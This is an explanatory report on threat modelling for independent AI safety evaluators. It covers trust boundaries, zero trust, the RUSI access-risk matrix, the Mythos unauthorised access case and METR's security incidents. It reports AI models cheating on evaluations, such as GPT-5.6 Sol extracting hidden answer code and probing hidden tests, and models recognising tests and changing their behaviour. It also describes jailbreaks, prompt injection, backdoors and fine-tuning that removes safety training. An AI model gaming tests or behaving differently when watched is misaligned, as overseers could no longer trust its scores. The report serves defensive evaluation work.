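# Threat modelling for independent AI safety evaluators: trust boundaries, zero trust and limits on access

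## What threat models, trust boundaries and zero trust mean in AI testing

A third-party evaluator is an organisation, separate from the company that built an AI model, that tests the model or examines the company's safety practices. There are a few dozen worldwide, according to one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own. SecureBio tests whether models have biological skills that could help someone make a weapon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Evaluators mostly work by giving a model questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to break them.

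Developers run such tests themselves, and they see far more of their own models than any outsider does. But they also write their own tests and then grade themselves, as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence put it in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, that speed and commercial pressure can leave blind spots even in a well-meaning team. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outsiders can confirm a company's findings, bring independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA made a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

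Using an outside evaluator keeps developers from grading their own models, but it doesn't make the results easier to generalize. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### A test with 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 questions on laboratory biology, with an answer key, and has shown them to nobody. A developer agrees to a test of an unreleased model, which stays on computers the developer rents from a cloud company. The evaluator gets a login to the developer's API (application programming interface), through which outside programs send text to the model and receive its replies. A script sends the questions, the evaluator marks the replies on its own machines, and a score goes into a public report. Bucknall, Trager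 and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe testing through the developer's own API as common practice.

A threat model for this test states what needs protection, from whom, how an attack could come, and which risks the parties accept. Software engineers often work from four questions, which *Threat Modeling in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides, takes from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well enough? *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a method that starts instead from selected data and models both the attack and the defence around it. This method suits AI testing because nearly everything worth stealing there is data.

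| Party | What it holds or can reach | What it has to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), design and training methods, versions without safeguards | The investment in the model, trade secrets, its reputation if an unsafe version leaks |
| Evaluator | The 1,000 questions, the answer key, the marking method | The usefulness of the test, its credibility, its access to future models |
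| Tested model | Each question it receives, plus any files and tools in the test environment | No asset of its own in this threat model; it is a possible attacker |
| Host of the computers | The machines on which the model runs | Its customers' confidence and the security of their data |
| Outside attacker | Whatever a stolen login or a software flaw opens | Little, beyond the cost of a failed attempt |
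| Users | Conversations and posts in the developer's logs or training data | Their privacy |

Developers fear that someone will copy the weights and run the model, or that rivals will use details of its design. Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model and access that outlasts the test.

The evaluator's concerns get less attention. If the 1,000 questions end up in training data, a later model may score highly only because it has seen them before. Biology questions can also contain dangerous knowledge that the evaluator would not want to spread. A developer that knows the marking method can raise a model's score without changing its ability.

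Such a list now includes the tested model, because it may cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Elsewhere it put exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR estimated that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. It considered neither figure a robust measurement.

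In the plain question-and-answer test, the answer key never leaves the evaluator's machines, so the model can't reach it directly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items are programming tasks, which the model solves in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from affecting anything outside. If the marking script is in the same sandbox, the model may be able to read it, so the evaluator has to protect its secrets from the model being tested.

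### Where the boundaries fall

A trust boundary is a point where data, code or people pass from one party's control to another's and need checking. Montana State University's *Threat Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, gives the short version: the place where the level of trust changes. In Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the recommended first step is a diagram of the system's parts with arrows for the data that flows between them. In the 1,000-question test, four flows cross a boundary:

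- The questions leave the evaluator's machines and enter the developer's API. From then on the developer can read and store them.
- The developer loads the weights onto the cloud company's machines, where the host's staff or an intruder might reach them.
- The replies travel back to the evaluator. If a reply contains program code and the evaluator runs it, the model's output is now acting on the evaluator's computer.
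- The score and the description of the test leave the evaluator for the public.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between developer and evaluator in set notation. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the developer, as the model's owner, wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the developer. If the two sets overlap (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. If what the evaluator wants to hide also overlaps with what the developer requires (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual. The exact version of the model belongs in the first overlap, because the evaluator needs it to know what the score describes, while the developer may have commercial reasons to keep it vague. The text of the questions can fall into the second. The developer only wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds,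 but the easy way to get that is to read the traffic, which includes the questions.

The evaluator has to trust the developer not to store the test questions. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify it. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test had the same doubt, so they tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept the fully private set away from the company's API.

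The evaluator must also trust that the model behind the API is the same one the public will get. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the case of Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when the test is taking place and it controls the system throughout.

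The developer cannot inspect the evaluator's computers, so it has to trust the evaluator to handle an unreleased model's replies carefully and to score them correctly. SecureBio does not give companies the solutions to its private tests and reports only summary statistics, so that no company can tune a model to particular tasks. That is sensible, but a developer who thinks a score is wrong cannot check the answers for mistakes.

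Neither of them can be sure that the model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. OpenAI's Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

Some checks help a little in detecting whether a model has already been exposed to test questions. SecureBio keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and compares scores on that set with scores on the rest. Suppose an evaluator picks 200 of its 1,000 questions at random as a holdout and uses the other 800 routinely. If a later model gets 80% on the 800 and 60% on the 200, it has very probably been exposed to the 800 before, since the gap is more than five times its standard error. A gap of five points could easily be due to chance. The check also becomes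 less reliable with use, because every run of the 200 through a developer's API exposes them too.

Another option is to move the model instead of the questions. In a programme NIST (2026) launched in July, developers submit models, other organisations submit datasets, and NIST runs the tests as a neutral host in a sealed-off environment. The questions stay hidden from the developer, but the developer must trust NIST with the model. At launch the programme had three tests and results from one model. Secure enclaves can reduce reliance on the host, because they encrypt part of a computer's memory so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it.

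### Zero trust

Older network security guarded the edge of the network, so a user or intruder who got past the firewall could reach much of what lay inside. Zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, does not grant access on the basis of network location or past approval. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) give the standard account in *Zero Trust Architecture*, which NIST published as SP 800-207. They assume that an attacker is already inside the network. Each request for a resource goes to a policy decision point, which allows or refuses it, and an enforcement point then opens or closes the connection.

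Beyond that checkpoint lies what they call an implicit trust zone. Their example is an airport: after the security check, passengers and staff mill about near the gates and everyone counts as trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to the thing it protects, so that the zone shrinks. They set out seven tenets, in substance these:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource.
2. All communication needs protection, wherever on the network it starts.
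3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task requires.
4. A dynamic policy decides each request, taking account of the requester's identity, the state of the device, and circumstances such as time or unusual behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all the devices it owns or works with, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access and continue during it.
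7. The organisation collects as much information as possible about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

In the third tenet, least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. In the example, the evaluator's login would allow only text queries to one model, from registered machines, for the ten days of the test. Someone who stole the login could still query an unreleased model for a few days, but could not use it to download the weights.

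Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal and say that uncertainty cannot be eliminated. An administrator who configures the policy can still make unapproved changes, and someone who steals a valid login can still reach whatever it gives access to. Security engineers call the part of a system on which everything else depends the "trusted computing base", an older term that the blog Shostack + Friends glosses as the part we trust to work right. Zero trust still requires trust, but moves it to the systems that check requests and limit what each approval allows.

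Zero trust also fits the two sides of an AI test unequally. An organisation uses it to guard its own resources, and Rose and colleagues note that a checkpoint cannot apply further policies to traffic that has passed it. The evaluator can therefore strictly control access to its 1,000 questions until it sends them, but not afterwards. The seventh tenet makes this worse, because a developer that follows it will want to inspect and log the traffic, which consists of the questions. Rose and colleagues warn that such stored records attract attackers. Good security at the developer can therefore reduce the evaluator's privacy, unless the two agree in advance on what the developer will record.

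### How much of the model an evaluator can reach

Least privilege depends on knowing what access a task needs, and people disagree about that in AI testing. Hurel and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries but sees only the outputs and basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) and full documentation.

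The level of access affects even a simple score. Suppose the 1,000 questions are multiple-choice and the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. With black-box access and one reply per question, chance alone gives the total a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. If the model answers without working through the problem first, an evaluator who can see the token probabilities can read the chance of a right answer from them and remove that noise without asking again. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that these probabilities can also help an outsider work out undisclosed features of the model's design. White-box access allows stronger methods, such as an automated search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, but it also brings the evaluator closest to the weights.

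### Not seeing, not taking away, not publishing

Some limits restrict what an evaluator can see. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, along with the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), but only through an API, so METR had no access to the weights. Short deadlines also limit how much an evaluator can examine. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although the voluntary AEF-1 standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators can object, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio commits to stating in its public report when it thinks its access was insufficient.

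An evaluator may see other material but not take it away. For example, it might study the weights on the developer's servers and leave without a copy. Bucknall and colleagues discuss several proposals of this kind and object that such arrangements leave the evaluator's work exposed to the developer. The evaluator also cannot repeat the analysis later unless the developer grants access again. Developers can face a similar limit. SecureBio's terms forbid companies from training on any part of its tests, even the parts that have passed through their systems.

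An evaluator may also learn things it cannot publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the resulting post. The review covered only confidential information, under an informal understanding, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public facts, and METR told readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

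The terms were looser for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could also withdraw silently before approving any of their non-public information for publication, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a fifth company started and dropped out. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), sometimes only the researchers directly involved are allowed to know which developer's unreleased model they are testing.

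Some of this secrecy is meant to protect the public. A 2025 Frontier Model Forum brief on biology tests proposes publishing some results, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private, because some findings could help a person do harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), calls for as much transparency as possible by default. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but does not let them remove unfavourable results, and it says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. If the evaluator in the example followed that rule, its readers would learn the score and whether anything important was missing, but they would have to take its word for both because the questions and replies would remain secret.

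## The RUSI taskforce's map of access and security risks

The fullest public threat model for evaluators' access is the May 2026 report by Hurel and colleagues. It came from a taskforce that RUSI set up to work out what could go wrong when a developer lets outsiders test its model, and what each side should do about it. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed. The report covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only tests by companies or independent researchers, not access by government regulators.

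Google paid for the project, and it also decides how much access evaluators get to its own models. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*, the project's web page, lists members from Google and Google DeepMind and from evaluators such as METR and Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. The meetings were closed, so readers can't tell who argued for which conclusion.

### Seven risks and their examples

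Hurel and colleagues name seven risks and treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of them. They warn that their examples don't necessarily come from third-party evaluations, and none is a clear case of a safety evaluator leaking something.

Model theft means that an adversary gets a working copy of the model, either by copying the weights or by querying the model often enough to train an imitation on its replies. The second method is called distillation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. OpenAI alleged misuse of its API rather than a break-in, so black-box access can be enough for this kind of theft.

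In capability reconstruction, the adversary learns enough about how a developer built its model to build a similar one. The report's example is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom it describes only as indicted. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Over about a year, Ding had uploaded more than two thousand pages, many of them about Google's AI chips and data-centre software, to a personal account. But Ding had an employee's access to Google's network.

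Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model. An adversary might poison its training data, insert a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behaviour) or remove its safety training by fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues give the example of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its maker said it was a version of GPT-J 6B fine-tuned on data about malware. The example fits poorly because the report excludes open models, and anyone could download GPT-J.

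A jailbreak or safety bypass does not change the model itself. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's safety training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model will process. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found a prompt injection flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send private data to an outside server.

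Credential compromise means that someone else gets an evaluator's login. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data.

Access persistence means that someone exploits a permission that remains after the job is done. The report's example is a Business Insider story about an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. That looks more like accidental exposure, since the story isn't about a permission that should have ended. The argument for including it is that an attacker who found the folder could have kept coming back.

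Accidental exposure covers leaks caused by mistakes or poor protection, with no adversary involved. The report's example is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. For weaponisation, the report cites Anthropic's disclosure that criminals had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in cyberattacks.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, announced a model in four sizes under a non-commercial research licence. Meta considered applications from academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society case by case, and those it approved could download the weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that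 the model was in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who looked for it.

Hurel and colleagues are only half right to blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection. Meta did not intend to give the weights to everyone, but whoever posted the link presumably did, and a Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process. The report also describes the release as a way to get safety and security work done. Meta did mention research on bias and toxicity, but its main aim was to give a model to researchers who lacked the computing power to train one.

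Meta had put its trust boundary at the application form. Once an approved researcher had the model file, Meta could not check each use of it or take it back. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or a sandbox on its own machines. With either, a careless researcher might have leaked a login, which Meta could have cancelled. But the senators acknowledged that having the full model allows research and testing that is harder on closed systems.

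### The Access–Risk Matrix

The RUSI report centres on a grid that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. HIGH means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access meaningfully helps, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited.

The executive summary refers to six kinds of access and the main text to seven. The matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data, which share a row in the earlier tables. An extra column for weaponisation brings the total to 64 cells. Hurel and colleagues rate 47 of them (13 HIGH, 26 MED and 8 LOW) and mark the rest as not applicable, shown here by a dash.

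| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and replies | MED | LOW | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | MED |
| Reading internals | HIGH | MED | – | MED | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Changing internals | MED | – | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Configuration | – | – | LOW | MED | – | MED | MED | MED |
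| Training data | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | HIGH | MED | – |
| Environment and tools | – | – | – | MED | – | – | – | HIGH |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | MED | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

The main danger of query access is a jailbreak, because a user needs only the right words to carry one out. The medium (MED) rating for theft refers to distillation.

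Someone who can read the model's internals can copy the weights outright. The HIGH rating for exposure covers accidents, such as a weight file left in badly configured cloud storage.

Changing internals, which includes fine-tuning, has four HIGH ratings, more than any other row. A person with this access could insert a backdoor or remove the model's safety training, and could keep making changes if nobody withdrew the permission.

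Configuration means the settings around the model, including the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. No risk in this row is rated HIGH. Someone who knows the system prompt can tailor a prompt injection to it.

In the report, training data includes knowledge of the developer's methods and data pipelines. The rating for reconstruction is HIGH because that knowledge is effectively a blueprint.

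The taskforce rates evaluation data and results HIGH for only one risk, exposure, because they can contain sensitive findings and methods. An attacker can also learn from them which weaknesses the developer has already found.

The environment consists of the tools and outside connections that let a model act. Material the model fetches through a tool may contain a prompt injection. The environment's HIGH rating is for persistence, because a backdoor in a connected tool could give an attacker lasting access.

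Only the computing infrastructure row has a rating in every cell. Server logins are valuable targets, and access at this level is the hardest to detect and revoke.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing internals is the riskiest type of access, and their ratings support this. They also conclude that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, although configuration has fewer HIGH ratings than either. Finally, they conclude that stolen credentials and lingering access amplify threats across every type of access, yet four cells in the columns for those two problems are blank. The strangest blank is for credentials in the environment row, because an earlier table in the same report lists API credentials as part of the environment and credential compromise as one of its risks. A developer shouldn't take a blank as permission to skip a control, because an evaluator whose right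 to read the weights never expired would be a serious problem whatever the cell shows.

Much of the grid describes access that evaluators hardly ever get. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer trained and deployed the model. The lower ratings in the top row therefore matter most today.

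### Controls and who is responsible

The report then matches controls to risks and assigns each group of controls to the developer or to both sides.

| Risk | Developer | Developer and evaluator together |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure enclaves, environments that block export | Access limited to the evaluation, session logs, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts, duty to destroy data |
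| Capability reconstruction | Separate compartments, access limited to the task, need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses, ban on collecting replies for distillation |
| Safety bypass | Sandboxed fine-tuning, restricted access to parts of the safety training | Time limits for attack testing, agreed procedure for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access by clearance or scope | Vetting, duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours, legal protection for good-faith research |
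| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, software that detects data leaving | Security training, plan for unexpected discoveries, duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Multifactor login, hardware keys, least privilege | Monitoring for unusual activity, duty to report breaches, security assessment of the evaluator before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular checks, departure checklist, search for dormant accounts |

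The taskforce makes the developer responsible for every technical control, and makes the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for nearly all the procedures and contract terms. Its executive summary says that responsibility is assigned to "developers, evaluators or both", but no control is assigned to the evaluator alone. In practice, only the evaluator can secure its own laptops and staff accounts. Joint responsibilities also require a named person at each organisation, because if both are supposed to watch for unusual logins, each may assume that the other is doing it.

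This table has no row for model manipulation, although the matrix rates it HIGH for anyone who can change the model's internals. The closest entry is sandboxed fine-tuning, which appears under safety bypass.

Some of these controls, such as session logs and reviews of query patterns, also reveal the test questions to the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluations are harder to trust when the developer can see these questions, but the RUSI matrix has no column for the risk that a developer learns the evaluator's secrets.

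### Four weeks of fine-tuning

The evaluator from the earlier example has put its 1,000 biology questions to an unreleased model. The model refused many of them and scored poorly, and the evaluator suspects that safety training hides part of what the model can do. The evaluator asks to fine-tune the model for four weeks, from Monday 5 April to Friday 30 April 2027.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to agree in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the source of the report's three access levels. They argue that fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary questions miss, and so gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

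The evaluator writes a few thousand training examples in which biology questions get full answers instead of refusals, using none of the 1,000 test questions. It uploads the examples through an API, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on its own servers, which the weights never leave. The evaluator then puts the 1,000 questions to both models. If the original scores 40% and the copy scores 70%, the safety training was probably hiding some ability, though part of the gain may be new knowledge from the examples.

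This job falls mainly under two rows of the matrix, queries and changing internals, and the login adds the risks of credentials. The threats and controls are roughly these:

- Someone could use the tuned copy to get help with a weapon. The HIGH ratings for safety bypass and weaponisation apply fully, because the purpose of the job is to make a version that no longer refuses. Only four named people get access, with hardware keys and registered machines, and the copy runs in a sandbox with no internet connection.
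- The developer could confuse the tuned copy with the original and release it. Manipulation rates HIGH because it can affect every later user of a model, which a separate copy cannot do unless it reaches the product. The developer stores the copies apart from its release systems and labels them.
- Someone could collect replies for distillation. Six versions of the model, each answering 1,000 questions ten times, produce 60,000 replies. A cap of 100,000 leaves room for failed runs and would stop anyone from collecting many more.
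- Token probabilities could reveal details of the model's design. If the questions are multiple-choice with four options, the developer can return the probabilities of those four letters and nothing else.
- The training examples or the replies could leak. Charnock and colleagues warn that both custom datasets and methods for getting past safeguards could help people misuse a model. Both sides encrypt this material, and the evaluator keeps it off personal laptops.
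- A login could be stolen, or could go on working in May. The developer watches for logins from new machines, and every login has an expiry date from the start.

The permissions do not all need to end on the same day.

| Permission | Holder | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Upload examples and start training runs | Two of the evaluator's staff | Friday 23 April |
| Query the original and the tuned copies | Four of the evaluator's staff | Friday 30 April |
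| Logins and hardware keys | The same four | Friday 30 April, automatically; both sides confirm on Monday 3 May that they no longer work |
| Keep the tuned copies, locked, in case of a dispute over the score | Developer | Friday 28 May |
| Keep the training examples and logged questions | Developer | Friday 28 May |
| Keep replies that contain dangerous detail | Evaluator | Friday 28 May |

Permission to train, the riskiest access, ends a week early because nobody needs it in the last week, which is for measurement. A training run that fails on 22 April may be impossible to repeat, so the contract should say who can approve an extension and how quickly.

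The evaluator needs the exact version of the model, a list of the safeguards that were switched on, and the log of each training run. It does not need to see the weights, the source code, the original training data, the servers or any user's conversations.

The evaluator can check that the training took place by adding a few harmless examples that define an invented word, then asking both versions what the word means. Only the tuned copy should give the right definition. But this does not show that the original is the model the public will get. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a great deal in the four weeks before release. The evaluator also cannot confirm that the developer deleted the examples on 28 May.

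### A stolen route into Mythos

A case from April 2026, before the report came out, fits its categories well. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a selected group of organisations. A handful of people from a private online forum gained access to it on the day of the announcement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at the AI training startup Mercor to work out where the model was. A source gave this account to Bloomberg and supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

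The RUSI report does not mention the case, but in its terms this was credential compromise followed by weeks of unauthorised use. The matrix rates credentials only MED for query access. That looks too low here, because the report defines HIGH as a primary mechanism, and the group would have found it much harder to get in without the contractor's credentials. The group did not need to steal the weights because it wanted to use Mythos, and access was enough for that.

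The recommended controls might not have stopped the group either. A hardware key offers little protection if its owner is part of the plot. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection, so a monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would have missed it. Checking the device behind each request, as zero trust requires, would have had a better chance of stopping the group.

The number of people with access also matters, because each extra login is another that could be stolen. Anthropic had admitted about 40 companies, and David Lindner of Contrast Security estimated that thousands of people inside them could probably use the model. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen". The matrix doesn't account for how many people hold a permission.

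### How far to trust the ratings

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to change. They say some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose too little about incidents to establish which are real. Only 16 of the 47 rated cells cite a source. No cell for credentials or persistence cites one, although these risks have the best-known history in ordinary computer security.

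The scale also doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A HIGH means only that a kind of access contributes a lot to an attack. Exposure of evaluation results and theft of the weights both get a HIGH, but theft of the weights would surely be worse for the developer. Anyone who uses the matrix for a real contract has to add likelihood and damage, which will differ from one model to the next.

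The report also distinguishes model misbehaviour from deliberate attacks and accidents, but it concentrates on the risks that people cause or enable. No row of the matrix treats the model as an attacker, so the evaluator in the fine-tuning example would have to add that threat. Three months after the report, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside evaluators.

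Misbehaviour also affects how much access evaluators need. At a RUSI event on 12 May, participants worried about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* records their view that API access is increasingly inadequate and that evaluators may need a model's raw reasoning and internal representations. The matrix lists the theft risk from reading a model's internals as HIGH.

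The matrix has 47 ratings of risk and none of benefit, so a cautious developer could read it as a case for refusing access. Hurel and colleagues anticipate this, and their first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Since every kind of access carries some risk, they want developers to match the controls to each test instead of imposing a blanket restriction. This is a reasonable answer, but the matrix would support it better if it also showed the risk of refusing access. Charnock and colleagues describe that risk as false negatives, dangerous abilities that go undetected because the evaluator had too little access or time.

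In June, Hurel discussed the misuse of security arguments in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A new US executive order provided for voluntary government access to some models for thirty days before release. Hurel asked whether thirty days was the minimum a security review needed or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The same question could apply to the deadline for the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had at most a week.

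## METR's security breaches and its rules for confidential data

An evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models is a target for attackers. From February 2026, the nonprofit METR had access to the most capable internal models of the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, including the models' raw chains of thought. An attacker who broke into METR might have reached all four companies' models. In an update on 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information either time.

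### Who inside METR knows what

In February, a few weeks before the theft, METR had described how it protects confidential information. It uses six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which restricts information to people on a particular project. The levels cover funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as access to models. Staff put the level at the start of document and Slack channel names so that nobody has to remember it. Software blocks them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

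Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it questions or read its replies. They also work on a secret copy of METR's software. The ordinary version of METR's agents is public and the core team can read the ordinary analysis code, so changes made there for a new model could reveal information about it.

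Much of the guidance is about conversation. METR warns staff about meeting titles shown on screens outside rooms, poor soundproofing, and bets on public prediction markets about things they may know from work. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something. If a researcher says that METR isn't testing company A's or company B's new model, but won't comment on company C's, the listener can infer that METR may be testing company C's. New staff practise with mock questions in one-to-one training, and METR logs and reviews slips and near misses.

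For logins, METR accepts only FIDO2, a standard that resists phishing because the user's key responds only to the genuine site. Most services also require a METR-approved device. To reach a model through METR's internal systems, a researcher logs in to a private network, and a proxy (a program that passes requests on to the model) then checks a token with every request, an arrangement close to zero trust.

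METR enforces updates on its own computers and limits which applications and browser extensions can run on them. It sends logs from most platforms to a central system that checks for hijacked accounts and unusual access to data. Software escalates any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor judges whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II audit would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

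### Four categories of data

The six levels apply to almost anything a member of staff might say or write. METR explained the attacks using a simpler scheme with four categories of company data, and it distinguished the data from the credentials that give access to more of it.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results already public | – |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs from public models | Keys to public models |
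| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or any that include hidden chain of thought | Keys to non-public models, to hidden chain of thought, or to models without their usual safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architecture, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | – |

METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers and tries not to slow down researchers who work only with categories 1 and 2. Even a public model moves into category 3 if its developer switches off the safeguards for METR, because anyone who stole the key could then use the model without safeguards.

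The scheme ranks information by confidentiality, which can differ a lot from its value to a thief. For example, a thief who wants free computing power doesn't need a secret model.

### March: a key to public models

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher managed them through a web application that was reachable from the internet but required a Google login. The application was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written the code from the researcher's instructions. A flaw in the code silently disabled the login check, and the application failed open, meaning that it let everyone in instead of blocking access. It stayed open for several days.

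METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching certificate transparency lists for new sites whose names suggested AI agents. These lists are public records of the security certificates that websites obtain. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and received it. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to show whose account it is using. The attacker also added their own login to the server so that they could come back.

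Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this figure is the credits' commercial value rather than a direct loss, because the developer, which METR hasn't named, had given them to METR for free.

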